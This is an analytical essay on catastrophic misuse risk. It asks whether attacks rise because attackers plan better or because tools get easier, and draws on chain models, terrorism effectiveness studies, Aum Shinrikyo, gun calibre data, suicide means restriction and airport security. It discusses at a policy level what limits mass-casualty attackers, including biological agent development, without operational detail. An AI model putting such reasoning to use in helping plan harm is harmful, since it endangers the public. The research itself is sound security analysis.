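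Outcomes alone therefore cannot show whether competence or difficulty has changed. If successful attacks rose 64-fold over a decade, attackers' chance of completing each of six steps might have doubled because they became more competent, as the goal-seeking claim holds, or because the steps became easier, as the accessibility claim holds.

Other kinds of evidence can distinguish greater competence from easier tasks. A driver who reaches every address on time may know the city well or may have a good navigation app, and a day without the app would show which. Someone who has become more competent keeps the ability when a particular tool is gone, and will often do better at unrelated tasks too. Better judgement should also show up in the choice of plan and in how people recover from setbacks, while a new piece of equipment should mainly improve the steps that use it.

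A trial that gives the tool to half the participants at random measures uplift, or how much the tool improves their results, but not what kind of help they got. Scoring the planning and the laboratory work separately would show which of them the tool improved, though an AI system that does the planning itself would still be both a tool and a source of competence.

The distinction matters in practice because it affects how much controlling tools would help. A supplier can withdraw a tool, restrict who uses it or change how it works, and this might reverse a rise in attacks that is mostly due to accessible tools. But if people have become better planners in the meantime, the same controls would leave much of the danger in place, because nobody can take away skills they have already learned.

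### Montague and the hardest step

So far every step has been equally difficult. Suppose instead that a weak actor has an even chance at five of six steps and one chance in 100,000 at the sixth. Among 10,000 such actors, the expected number of successes is 0.003. Making the five easier steps certain would raise that number to 0.1, a 32-fold gain that still leaves success unlikely. Removing only the hard step would raise it from 0.003 to more than 300. A tool's value to an attacker can therefore depend almost entirely on whether it helps with the hardest step.

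Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a step of this kind. He presents his preprint as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that biohackers and disgruntled graduate students, though individually a very small threat, together make up "the bulk of the danger". Their abstract instead concludes that the expected perpetrator is highly powered. Weak actors become the main threat only when the number of necessary steps falls. Montague's summary fits the case with few steps but omits the main result. He is right, however, that they allowed for one step being much harder than the rest.

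Montague's argument concerns biological agents with global effects. He maintains that such an agent must spread by itself over large areas, be new to the people defending against it, and, like any other technology, come out of repeated rounds of design, building and testing. How an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, including the behaviour of its hosts. Montague infers that a developer cannot calculate a new agent's spread from its design and would have to test it after every change, which would be slow and expensive. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it. He thinks better biotechnology and AI would not remove the obstacle, which is a lack of data about the world.

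If so, only well-resourced developers who set out to create such an agent would have a realistic chance of doing so, and no one would be likely to create one by accident. Individuals and very small groups would add little to the risk even if there were many of them, since 10,000 people with a one-in-a-billion chance each have a combined chance of one in 100,000. Montague expects most states to abstain because they have easier ways to make war, which leaves organizations that can pool the resources of many members, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

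The argument gives a plausible reason to think that new pandemic agents are harder to create than laboratory advances suggest, but its figures for how much harder are less well supported. Montague explicitly offers his model as a substitute for missing empirical data, and he derives the difficulty from general considerations about ecosystems and engineering instead of measuring it. A factor of ten thousand also leads to quite different conclusions from a factor of ten million when there are thousands or millions of weak actors.

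The model also covers only part of the catastrophic misuse in the title, because it leaves out agents that defenders already know. Montague considers these significantly less dangerous, since doctors would have tests, treatments and experience to draw on, but he does not call them harmless. An outbreak that killed several thousand people before a competent response contained it would still count as catastrophic misuse here. He also defines the actor as whoever develops the agent, even if someone else uses it. A weak group that obtained a finished weapon from a strong one would have skipped development, the hardest step.

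Different views about the chain lead to opposite policies. Montague concludes that access controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, add little security because anyone who can afford the testing could get round them. He wants intelligence agencies to look for the large programmes that testing requires. A forum post, *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, attributes most of the risk to people and groups with few resources, so it prioritises DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. The two positions differ mostly on whether the chain will still contain a step that such people cannot complete.

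Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, have since complained that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" (in an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). They believe this leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. Their view is much more consistent with the long-chain result of 2020 than with Montague's summary.

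### What the chain leaves out

Walsh warns that chain models may oversimplify the parts of an attack, and that real attacks may not include every step. Several of the simplifications could reverse the results of the worked example.

**Repeated attempts.** In the simple chain, one failure ends the attempt. If a weak actor could try each step up to ten times, with the same 10 per cent chance each time, the chance of passing each step would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With six steps, the 10,000 weak actors would then have 763 expected successes instead of 0.01. This favours the goal-seeking claim, because noticing a failure, correcting it and carrying on are all part of pursuing a goal well. Persistence helps much less if the actor doesn't understand what went wrong and makes the same mistake every time.

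**Detection.** Retrying takes time and can attract attention. If each failure carried a one-in-five chance of arrest, the 763 expected successes would fall to about 17, removing nearly all the benefit of persistence. Longer chains also give the authorities more chances to notice the attacker, so a tool that shortens the chain can reduce the risk of detection as well as the risk of failure.

**Correlated steps.** The model allows for some correlation, since a powerful actor does better at every step, but it treats actors of equal power as interchangeable. If one weak actor in ten always succeeded and the other nine always failed, the average success rate at each step would still be 10 per cent. Yet 1,000 of the 10,000 weak actors would complete all six steps, compared with an expected 0.01 if the steps were independent. The true number presumably lies between the two. Multiplying average success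 rates can therefore badly understate the danger from a large and varied group, and Walsh's method of drawing each step separately has the same weakness.

**Choice of plan.** The chain begins after the actor has chosen a method, but people can choose methods with fewer steps. Suppose a six-step plan would kill 100,000 people and a two-step plan would kill 10. For a weak actor who passes each step with probability 0.1, both plans have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths. If the actor becomes twice as likely to pass each step, the expected toll rises to 6.4 deaths for the long plan and 0.4 for the short one. Greater competence therefore makes complicated, catastrophic plans more attractive relative to simple ones, at least to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

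A tool can have the opposite effect if it makes the simple plans easier. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* makes a related point about AI, which can improve an attacker's planning and coordination but also makes bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks easier. The article concludes that AI has not yet changed the calculation much for someone who wants to cause harm. By this reasoning, biological attacks might not become more popular, though total harm could still rise if every method became easier.

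**Intent among strong actors.** In the worked example, all ten strong actors attempt an attack. If powerful organizations usually have too much to lose, as Montague suggests of states, the expected number of attempts by strong actors might be 0.1 instead of 10. The crossover would then move from about three steps to just over five, and weak actors would be the more likely source of most attacks. Sandberg and Nelson's result about powerful perpetrators therefore depends partly on how intent varies with power.

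### Sotos's simpler model

Sotos (2017) avoids the steps altogether. He wanted to estimate how long technical civilizations survive once biotechnology gives many individuals the power to destroy them, and later published the model as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). It has two parameters. E is the number of people able to end civilization, counting only those who have everything the attack requires, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilization survives for y years is

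C(y) = (1 − P)ᴱʸ.

This is the calculation behind Bostrom's argument about easy weapons, with time added. Civilization has an even chance of ending within about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years, which is its median survival time. If a million people have the ability and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it, the median is about 700 years.

Risk depends only on the product of E and P, so multiplying the number of capable people by ten raises it as much as making each of them ten times as likely to act. E rises by one whether a person becomes capable because the tool got easier to use or because they became more competent, so E is not a measure of accessibility. P is not a measure of goal-seeking either, since it depends on intent as well as on whether people who want to act follow through. The model shows how fast risk grows with the number of capable people, but not why that number is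 growing.

It also holds E and P constant, which is doubtful because the concern is that E will rise. Suppose that 10,000 people have the ability now and that P is one in a billion. If E stays constant, the median survival time is about 69,000 years. If E grows tenfold every decade, the median falls to 42 years, by which time about 160 million people have the ability. The rate of growth is invented, but the calculation shows that a small starting number gives little protection if E grows quickly. Either starting with 1,000 people or cutting P to a tenth would raise the median only to 52 years.

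## What better goal-seeking would change for violent actors

In a chain model, small gains in competence compound over many steps. Their practical effect would depend on how badly violent people plan now and whether they aim to cause mass death.

### Why unscrupulous people might gain more

One can argue for the goal-seeking claim without any evidence about violence. Suppose a new method helps groups make better decisions whatever their aims, for example by combining many people's forecasts. Criminals can use it as well as charities. Unscrupulous people can choose among all the ways of reaching a goal, including the honest, legal and cooperative ones to which scrupulous people limit themselves. The best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, so someone who can find the best option should do at least as well without scruples as with them.

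Better decision-making doesn't necessarily help unscrupulous people more. Comparing A and B shows how well people could do by always choosing the best method, not how much they would improve on their current choices. Suppose there are two honest methods, worth 4 and 6 points, and two dishonest ones, worth 2 and 10. If people stop choosing at random and always pick the best method, a scrupulous person goes from an average of 5 points to 6, while an unscrupulous person, who can use all four methods, goes from 5.5 to 10. But if the dishonest methods are worth 6 points each, the unscrupulous person goes from 5.5 to 6 and gains less than the scrupulous one. The argument is strongest when people are overlooking a very effective dishonest method. Many honest methods also depend on trust, so people known for breaking promises may not be able to use all of A.

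Conspirators face further obstacles. Tools that pool judgement tend to work better with more participants, but each extra conspirator might expose the plot. If each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance of exposure is about 10 per cent for a group of five and 64 per cent for a group of 50. Some terrorist cells may have less to fear from informers, though. Domineering leaders may reject a tool that could prove them wrong. However, some might like a system that only works for groups, because a lone dissenter couldn't use it to test an opinion.

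Promoters could also offer such tools first to charities, research institutes and democratic governments, but other people would eventually learn about them. Groups convinced of their own goodness are a concern too. They have committed some of the worst violence, and better decisions would make them more effective against people they hate. None of the obstacles to group tools applies to a single attacker who learns to plan better.

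### How rarely terrorists achieve their aims

Abrahms (2006), a political scientist, examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. He identified 42 policy objectives, such as ending an occupation or establishing an Islamic state, and rated the outcome of each as a total, partial, limited or non-existent success. The groups had been active since 1978 on average, so they had had plenty of time to achieve their objectives. He credited terrorism with every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have contributed.

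The groups achieved 3 of the 42 objectives, or 7 per cent. Two of these successes were Hezbollah's, against multinational peacekeepers and later Israeli forces in Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of parts of Sri Lanka, which they have since lost. Counting limited successes raises the success rate to 17 per cent. For comparison, Abrahms cites a rate of 34 per cent for economic sanctions, which few people consider very effective.

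Groups that wanted territory succeeded in three cases out of eight, and groups that wanted to transform or destroy a society failed in all 22. The choice of target mattered even more. Every success went to a group that attacked mostly military and diplomatic targets rather than civilian ones. Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people infer someone's aims from the effects of their actions. When civilians are killed, the public concludes that the attackers want to destroy its society and sees no point in concessions, even if the actual demands are modest.

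Larger samples give similar results. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes a finding that 4 per cent of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. *The effectiveness of terrorism* cites three large studies in which 7 to 13 per cent of groups achieved some or all of their stated objectives.

These results are weaker evidence of bad planning than they seem. Abrahms measures only whether terrorism achieves its political goals, which he distinguishes from both the quality of a group's reasoning and the amount of damage it does. A weak group may pick the best of several bad options and still lose. A group can also fail politically while being very effective at killing, which is all that catastrophic misuse requires. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, yet Abrahms rates one of its four objectives in his study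 a limited success and the rest complete failures.

### Deadlier methods left unused

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern judges terrorists by how many people they kill. Only about 35 per cent of the attacks in one large database injured anyone. Many terrorist groups spend months or years on elaborate plots that kill nobody except perhaps the attacker, while individuals with no organization and hardly any preparation have sometimes killed dozens of people by ordinary means. Gwern concludes that terrorists fail to use far deadlier methods that are cheap and within their reach.

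If lack of access kept death tolls low, attackers would presumably make full use of the means they already had. The methods they leave unused suggest that they either can't find and carry out a deadlier plan or don't especially want the extra deaths. If competence is the limit, the goal-seeking claim has strong support, since better planning could greatly increase the harm without any new technology, but most of that increase might not happen if the limit is motive.

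Gwern's comparison is somewhat unfair to terrorists, however, because it sets the deadliest individual killers from a list of records against typical terrorist attacks. Many individual attackers kill few people too. Groups that plan for months also give the police more time to find them, so some of their low death toll may be due to good policing instead of bad planning.

Most of the unused methods would also kill dozens or hundreds of people rather than thousands. At the scale of thousands, the September 2001 attacks are the best example for the goal-seeking claim. Airliners had been flying for decades, and the 19 hijackers added training, money, patience and a plan. But Gwern regards the death toll as partly an accident, and the plot took years and relied on an international network. One case can't show how often good planning would produce a similar result.

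### Incompetence, belonging or restraint

Whether better reasoning would make terrorists deadlier depends on why they kill so few people now.

| Explanation for low death tolls | Likely effect of better reasoning |
|---|---|
| Attackers want many deaths but plan badly | More deaths with the same tools |
| Attackers mainly want status and belonging | Little change in deaths, and some members may leave |
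| Attackers want political gains that limited violence can bring | More skilful coercion, but little mass killing |

There is plenty of evidence that terrorist groups pursue their goals incompetently. Al-Qaeda's leaders claimed that the September 2001 attacks cost them $500,000 and the United States more than $500 billion, yet the group rarely attempted anything comparable. Gwern describes a leader who criticized his operatives for buying a new fax machine when a used one would have done, and members of Italy's Red Brigades who spent more time on paperwork than on training or attacks. In Iraq, al-Qaeda spent most of its money on its members, including payments to the families of imprisoned or dead members, though these payments may have been a sensible way to keep people loyal.

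Gwern objects that stupidity might explain why one group fails but not why nearly all of them do. One possible answer is that competent people usually have better things to do than join a terrorist group. If so, most groups would be incompetent, and a planning method that anyone could use might change a great deal.

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) favors the explanation that terrorists are rational people who mainly want close ties with one another. He lists several habits that are hard to explain if they mainly want political results. Groups turn down compromises that would give them much of what they asked for, fight rivals with the same platform, and carry on after their grievances have been resolved. On this view, terrorists pursue their goals quite well, and outsiders are mistaken about those goals. Gwern adds that an elaborate plot is more fun to discuss with friends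 than an effective but boring one.

Readers challenged this in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Terrorism is not about Terror*. One asked why people who want company don't go to the pub, which is much safer, and why some societies have more terrorism than others when people everywhere socialize. Another thought that terrorists want propaganda, which would explain their preference for spectacular attacks over deadly ones. Gwern replied that unclaimed attacks outnumber claimed ones by about two to one, and that an attack is poor propaganda if nobody knows what it was for.

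In *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues think Abrahms goes too far in rejecting political motives. They argue that the behavior he finds puzzling makes strategic sense once one considers relations between a group's leaders and its supporters. For example, fighting a rival with the same platform could be a sensible way to compete for recruits.

Other critics find that terrorism sometimes works. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) studied African civil wars month by month from 1989 to 2010 and found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to be offered negotiations and won more concessions. Thomas argues that attacks show civilians that the state can't protect them, which weakens its hold on the population. *Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor 2010) compared places in Israel with different numbers of attacks between 1988 and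 2006 and found that local attacks made people more willing to give up territory. *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo 2024) offers a theory in which a government makes concessions to win over a terrorist group's supporters, so that the group is easier to defeat. The supporters may then get what they want even if the terrorists never do.

These findings conflict less with Abrahms's than the titles suggest. Thomas counts an invitation to talks as a gain, while Abrahms compares outcomes with a group's main objectives. The rebels she studied were also fighting a war against the state, and governments may negotiate more with strong rebels, who may also attack more often. One reader of Gwern's essay complained that hardly anyone in politics achieves their objectives, and that Britain would not have compromised with the Irish Republican Army without terrorism. Gwern replied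 that Northern Ireland still exists. Both are right about the facts but disagree about what counts as success.

The studies that find terrorism works also suggest that too much of it can backfire. Gould and Klor found that Israelis became less accommodating beyond a certain number of attacks. According to *Doing Well by Doing Bad* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2014), killing civilians helps insurgents politically until the toll approaches thousands per month, when it may become counterproductive. If that is right, an insurgent group with political aims would have reason to stop short of catastrophe, and better reasoning should make it more likely to do so. It might still want a weapon of mass destruction to threaten people with, which would carry its own risks.

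Abrahms and Philip Potter later studied what happens when a group's leadership weakens. Abrahms writes in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015) that drone strikes on leaders make groups more likely to attack civilians. Junior members may want to prove themselves, and they have fewer resources for attacking well-defended targets. Experienced leaders are also more likely to understand the political risks of indiscriminate violence. This is evidence that incompetence isn't the only thing protecting civilians. If it were, well-led groups should kill more of them. But a reader asked for case-by-case evidence that the leaders know better. Groups that hope to end the world also may not care about political risks.

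Each of the three explanations probably fits some attackers. The important ones for catastrophic risk are attackers who want mass deaths, either as an end in itself or as part of a larger plan. They are a small minority of the groups in these studies.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Few groups that wanted to kill on a large scale have had as much money and education as Aum Shinrikyo. Middle East Forum's *The Limits of Terrorism* includes it among the failures in Abrahms's sample. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the sect in the 1980s, and by 1995 it had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. It ran businesses and took its members' savings, and estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Several senior members, including a chemist, a physicist and a heart surgeon, had trained at good universities.

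Asahara and 24 followers stood for the Japanese parliament in 1990, and all lost. The sect then began trying to kill large numbers of people. It released biological agents several times over the next few years, including a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but caused no known deaths with them. In June 1994 members killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin. Their sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 13 and sent thousands to hospital. Police raided the sect two days later, and Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

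Poor organization explains some of these failures. Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted. The sect had murdered people who crossed it, so subordinates had good reason not to bring him bad news. The sect also spread its efforts over germs, toxins, nerve agents, rifles, a Russian helicopter and a sheep station in Australia, where members looked for uranium. Its large chemical plant never worked as planned. In January 1995 a newspaper reported chemical traces near the sect's compound, and members destroyed much of what they had made. When the leaders expected a police raid that March, they had a new batch made in a hurry.

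Technical difficulty must explain some of the rest. The same leader oversaw both programmes with the same money, and only the chemical one killed anybody. This suggests biology was harder, perhaps because it relied more on tacit knowledge. But different people ran the two programmes, and the sect's chemist may simply have been more able than its biologist.

Aum shows that a conspiracy can last for years without a fatal leak, partly because the police were slow to act against a religious organization. The case also fits the idea that domineering leaders make poor use of other people's judgement. A better-run sect would presumably have noticed its failures sooner and spent less on hopeless projects, but it might still have failed at the hardest biological steps. If Aum had had access to a weapon as simple as Bostrom's "easy nukes", its bad management would hardly have mattered. A leader who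 reasoned more clearly might also have realized that a gas attack on commuters would bring in the police without putting him in power.

### Reasoning that leads away from violence

Better reasoning can make people less dangerous if it shows them that violence is not getting them what they want. Gwern quotes research on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, in which nonviolence significantly raised the odds that a government would comply. People with political aims who took this seriously would have reason to stop killing. Some do stop, and *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that 43 per cent of groups end by joining the political process. That is hard to reconcile with Abrahms's view that terrorists seldom take such opportunities, though a group may refuse several times before it accepts.

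Individuals also change their minds. The Middle East Forum, an advocacy organization, cites al-Sharif, an influential jihad theorist who came to denounce violence. He did so in an Egyptian prison, so it is hard to know how much reasoning contributed. Groups that enter politics may likewise have been exhausted or defeated rather than persuaded.

Evidence that killing fails to win concessions may dissuade people who use violence as a means to something else, but it will not move someone who wants as many people as possible to die. Better reasoning could therefore reduce ordinary terrorism while making catastrophe more likely. Suppose that political groups carry out 100 attacks a year that kill five people each, while ten attempts at mass murder each have a 0.01 per cent chance of killing 100,000. The expected toll is 500 deaths from the political attacks and 100 from the others. If better reasoning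 halves the number of political attacks but makes each attempt at mass murder ten times as likely to succeed, the expected toll rises from 600 to 1,250, even though there are far fewer attacks.

These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if clearer thinking also led enough would-be mass murderers to abandon their aims. That may happen when the aim rests on a factual mistake, such as a false prophecy or a delusion about who caused the person's troubles, but it is less likely when the aim is simply revenge.

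### Whether a more intelligent population would be safer

A related debate is whether raising human intelligence in general would make existential catastrophe less likely. tsvibt argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that it would. The essay mainly concerns the risk that people build an AI more capable than themselves and lose control of it, but several of its arguments are also relevant to misuse.

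One argument is a reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best, then making them more intelligent probably would reduce it. tsvibt doesn't consider this a proof. For misuse, the first premise is also open to doubt, because a less intelligent population would have fewer people able to build a terrible weapon, as well as fewer able to stop one.

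The stronger argument is that helping takes more understanding than hurting. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. tsvibt infers that a lack of ideas limits good outcomes but not bad ones, so extra brainpower should mostly help produce good ones. This applies to misuse only if people who want to do great harm can already do it. If the worst weapons still take rare talent to build, a lack of ideas also limits the people trying to build them.

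In terms of Yudkowsky's quip about a falling IQ threshold, raising everyone's intelligence by 15 points would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 160 to 145. In the earlier calculation, that change raised the expected number of people both willing and able from 0.25 to 11. Millions of people who want to prevent catastrophe would also become more capable, but whether they could stop all 11 depends on how hard the weapon is to defend against.

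tsvibt accepts that people who hurt others would be able to do more of it, but expects the moral majority to become better at restraining them, provided that the enhancement is widely available. If only a few people had it, they might escape society's control. Attackers also have an advantage that the essay mentions in another context, which is that they can often try again after a failure, while a society may get only one chance to avoid disaster.

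Some people accept that intelligence should rise but would improve rationality first, because it might make people more careful about how they use their other abilities. The usual reply is that rationality is much harder to improve, since many people dislike learning and would be far more willing to take a pill that made them smarter. Small gains in rationality may also make people worse off or more harmful before larger gains help. A violent person, for example, might become able to carry out a complicated plan before being able to see that it will not achieve what they want.

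## What happens when deadly means become easier or harder to get

The effect of deadly tools is easier to study than the effect of better planning, because a deadly product sometimes spreads through a country, or disappears from it, within a few years. People's intentions and abilities usually change more slowly, so a sudden rise or fall in deaths during those years is probably due to the tool. Researchers call such a change in availability a natural experiment. It provides weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because other things can change in the same years, but nobody could run a controlled experiment on this question.

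### The gun or the person holding it

Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, describe an old dispute about what determines whether an assault victim dies. Some criminologists think it is mainly the attacker's determination, because someone who really wants to kill will find a way to do it with whatever weapon is at hand. Courts in effect agree, since they punish fatal shootings more severely than non-fatal ones. In 1972 Franklin Zimring challenged this view by comparing fatal and non-fatal shootings. The victims, attackers and circumstances were very similar in both groups, and many survivors would have died if the bullet had taken a slightly different path. People hit by more powerful guns died more often, an effect Zimring called "instrumentality".

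Experts on gun policy still disagree about how often killers would substitute other means for guns. RAND, an American research organisation, asked experts to suppose that a policy had prevented some gun homicides and to estimate what share of those killings would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90 per cent among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20 per cent among those who favoured restrictive ones.

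Braga and Cook repeated Zimring's comparison with better data. Boston police recorded 221 deaths and 1,012 non-fatal woundings in criminal shootings from 2010 to 2014. Braga and Cook examined nearly all the deaths and a random sample of about 300 survivors, and could establish the gun's calibre in 367 cases. They used calibre, the diameter of the bullet, as a measure of the gun's power. The comparison works only if people with powerful guns were not also more determined or better shots. They therefore checked whether calibre was related to the victim's age, sex, race and criminal record, the motive, the place, the number of shots, or the number and position of the wounds. It was unrelated to any of them, as would be expected if the guns had been assigned at random.

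The odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) were 2.3 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small one, and 4.5 times as high with a large one (plausible range 2.4 to 8.7). When Braga and Cook's counts are scaled up to all 1,233 shootings, about 12 per cent of people shot with small guns died, 16 per cent with medium ones and 29 per cent with large ones. They estimate that there would have been 39.5 per cent fewer deaths if every gun had been small and the shootings had otherwise been the same. The scaled-up counts, with no statistical adjustment, give a fall of about a third, so the result does not depend heavily on their model.

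Braga and Cook acknowledge that some shooters with large guns may still have been more determined in ways that can't be seen from the wounds. The data also come from a single city. The Trace, a news site, quotes Cook as saying that the type of weapon matters "in addition to" the attacker's intention and skill. Among the dead, 65 per cent had more than one wound, compared with 27 per cent of the survivors, which may partly reflect how hard the shooter was trying to kill.

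Determined shooters did not have more powerful guns, which is odd, because someone who had planned a killing with care would presumably have chosen one. Most of these shootings arose from disputes over gangs or drugs, and the attackers seem to have used whatever gun they had. That is partly why it is easy to separate the weapon's effect from the shooter's determination in Boston. Among people who choose their weapons carefully, the more determined would also have the more powerful guns, and someone with a weaker gun might look for a better one.

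### Household gas and pesticides

The Boston study covers only cases in which someone had already fired a gun, so it cannot show whether people denied one deadly means would turn to another or not act at all. The best evidence on that comes from suicide records, because health authorities have kept them for whole countries over decades.

During the 1960s and early 1970s, Britain changed its household gas supply to a much less toxic kind. Suicides in England and Wales fell by 35 per cent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they continued to rise in most other European countries. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports these figures and notes that gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Gas suicides therefore fell by about 2,300, and total suicides by about 2,000. If nothing else had changed,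 nearly nine in ten of the gas deaths prevented were not replaced by suicides using another method. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that opportunity matters even for deeply motivated acts, and that the same should hold for crime.

Later work complicates this account. Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, report that suicide by other methods rose by 28 per cent in England and Wales and by 57 per cent in Scotland, where the overall rate fell by only 10 per cent. The 1963 and 1975 totals imply a much smaller rise in England and Wales, of about 8 per cent, so the size of the rise seems to depend on which years are compared. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that the pattern also varied by age and sex. A rise in another method partly offset the fall among women and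 younger men, and the fall was most marked in older men.

Suicides by other methods may have risen because more people became suicidal for unrelated reasons, rather than because people switched methods. Unemployment in Britain was rising over the same period. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by methods other than gas from 1955 to 1980. On this reading, total suicides would have risen if the gas had not changed. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, offer a similar explanation for the smaller effects in Scotland and the Netherlands, but they could not rule out substitution there.

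Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, judged that neither improved psychiatric services nor voluntary organisations could have caused the fall in suicides. Gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. Better care would presumably have reduced suicides by other methods too, but those mostly rose.

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose after highly toxic pesticides became widely available and fell after the government banned the worst of them. The pesticides spread among small farms from the 1960s, and *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* attributes the rise in suicide up to the 1980s to their introduction. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* puts the rate at 17 per 100,000 people in 1977 and 47 in 1995, then among the highest in the world. The bans came in stages between 1984 and the mid-1990s, and by 2005 the rate had fallen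 to 24. According to the same paper, the changes match pesticide regulation better than employment, divorce or civil conflict. Better transport and medical care may have contributed to the fall.

The wish to self-harm does not seem to have become rarer. Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, report that hospital admissions for poisoning rose by more than 40 per cent between 2004 and 2010, while the share of pesticide patients who died roughly halved. We would expect this if the available poisons had changed but people's intent had not. However, suicide rates among people under 26 had begun to fall in the early 1980s, more than a decade before the last of the early bans, so the bans may not explain the whole decline.

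*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examines a second round of bans, phased in from 2008. The overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015. Pesticide suicides halved and other suicides rose by only 2 per cent, but other suicides had been falling before the bans, so that small rise may understate substitution. Measured against the earlier trends, there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected in 2015 but only 495 fewer suicides overall. This suggests that other methods offset nearly half of the reduction in pesticide suicides, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate models. The paper also gives two figures for the excess in other suicides, 23 and 43 per cent above trend.

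Britain and Sri Lanka are the best-known cases partly because the effects there were so large. Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 evaluations of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, suicides by the restricted means fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 in those evaluations, while all suicides fell by a median of just 0.09. Overall rates change for many reasons, so this doesn't show that most restrictions fail, but it is a reason not to generalise from two countries. In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) combined 20 earlier reviews and still concluded that bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduce suicide rates, though they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low quality.

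Restricting access to deadly means probably works mostly by gaining time. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so a person who cannot act at once may never act. *Regional variation in suicide rates in Sri Lanka between 1955 and 2011* adds that many pesticide poisonings in Asia involve little intent to die. People in a passing crisis used the product within reach, so they had a better chance of recovering when that product was less dangerous.

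### Metal detectors

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after several years of frequent hijackings. The economist William Landes, who looked only at hijackings, found far fewer of them over the next three years, which suggests that the detectors were a great success by that measure.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) counted several kinds of transnational terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They related the number of attacks of each kind to earlier numbers of every kind, then estimated how much each changed when a new policy began, so they could detect whether one kind fell as another rose. After airports introduced metal detectors, they found fewer hijackings and fewer incidents involving diplomats, but more kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. The University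 of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijacking to other complicated operations as roughly one for one.

Economists had expected something like this. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) predicts that when one type of attack becomes more expensive, difficult or risky, rational terrorists will switch to others. Suppose a group values a hijacking at 10 points, a kidnapping at 8 and doing nothing at 0, after accounting for the money, effort and risk involved. If airport security cuts the value of a hijacking to 3, a group that compares its options will switch to kidnapping and lose only 2 points. A group that never considers kidnapping will keep hijacking for 3 points or, if discouraged, give up. A competent attacker therefore loses at most the difference in value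 between its best and second-best options when its best option is restricted.

The value of controlling a tool therefore depends on who wants to use it. As malicious users get better at pursuing their goals, controls on any single tool will achieve less if those users have another tool nearly as good. This supports the goal-seeking claim, and it applies even when the controls work perfectly. Governments can respond by making many kinds of attack harder at once, or by acting on the group instead of the method. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes economic models in which a government chooses between making attacks harder, destroying a group's resources and making nonviolent politics easier, and the terrorists then choose their campaign in response.

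One-for-one substitution has less support from evidence than from theory. A systematic review of counter-terrorism measures, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations. The review reports that detectors reduce hijackings, but it raises a shift to other methods only as a possibility. Kidnappings could have increased in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, since a hijacking endangers a planeload of people and most kidnappings endanger one or two.

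Some hijackers in this period were desperate people rather than the calculating terrorists of the theory, such as a man facing trial for fraud and another who felt worthless. Many later admitted that news footage of earlier hijackings had given them the idea. Enders and Sandler's data cover only transnational terrorism. A lonely man who hijacked a plane to get on television might not have turned to another kind of attack if hijacking had been too hard.

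### Vehicles, which anyone could get

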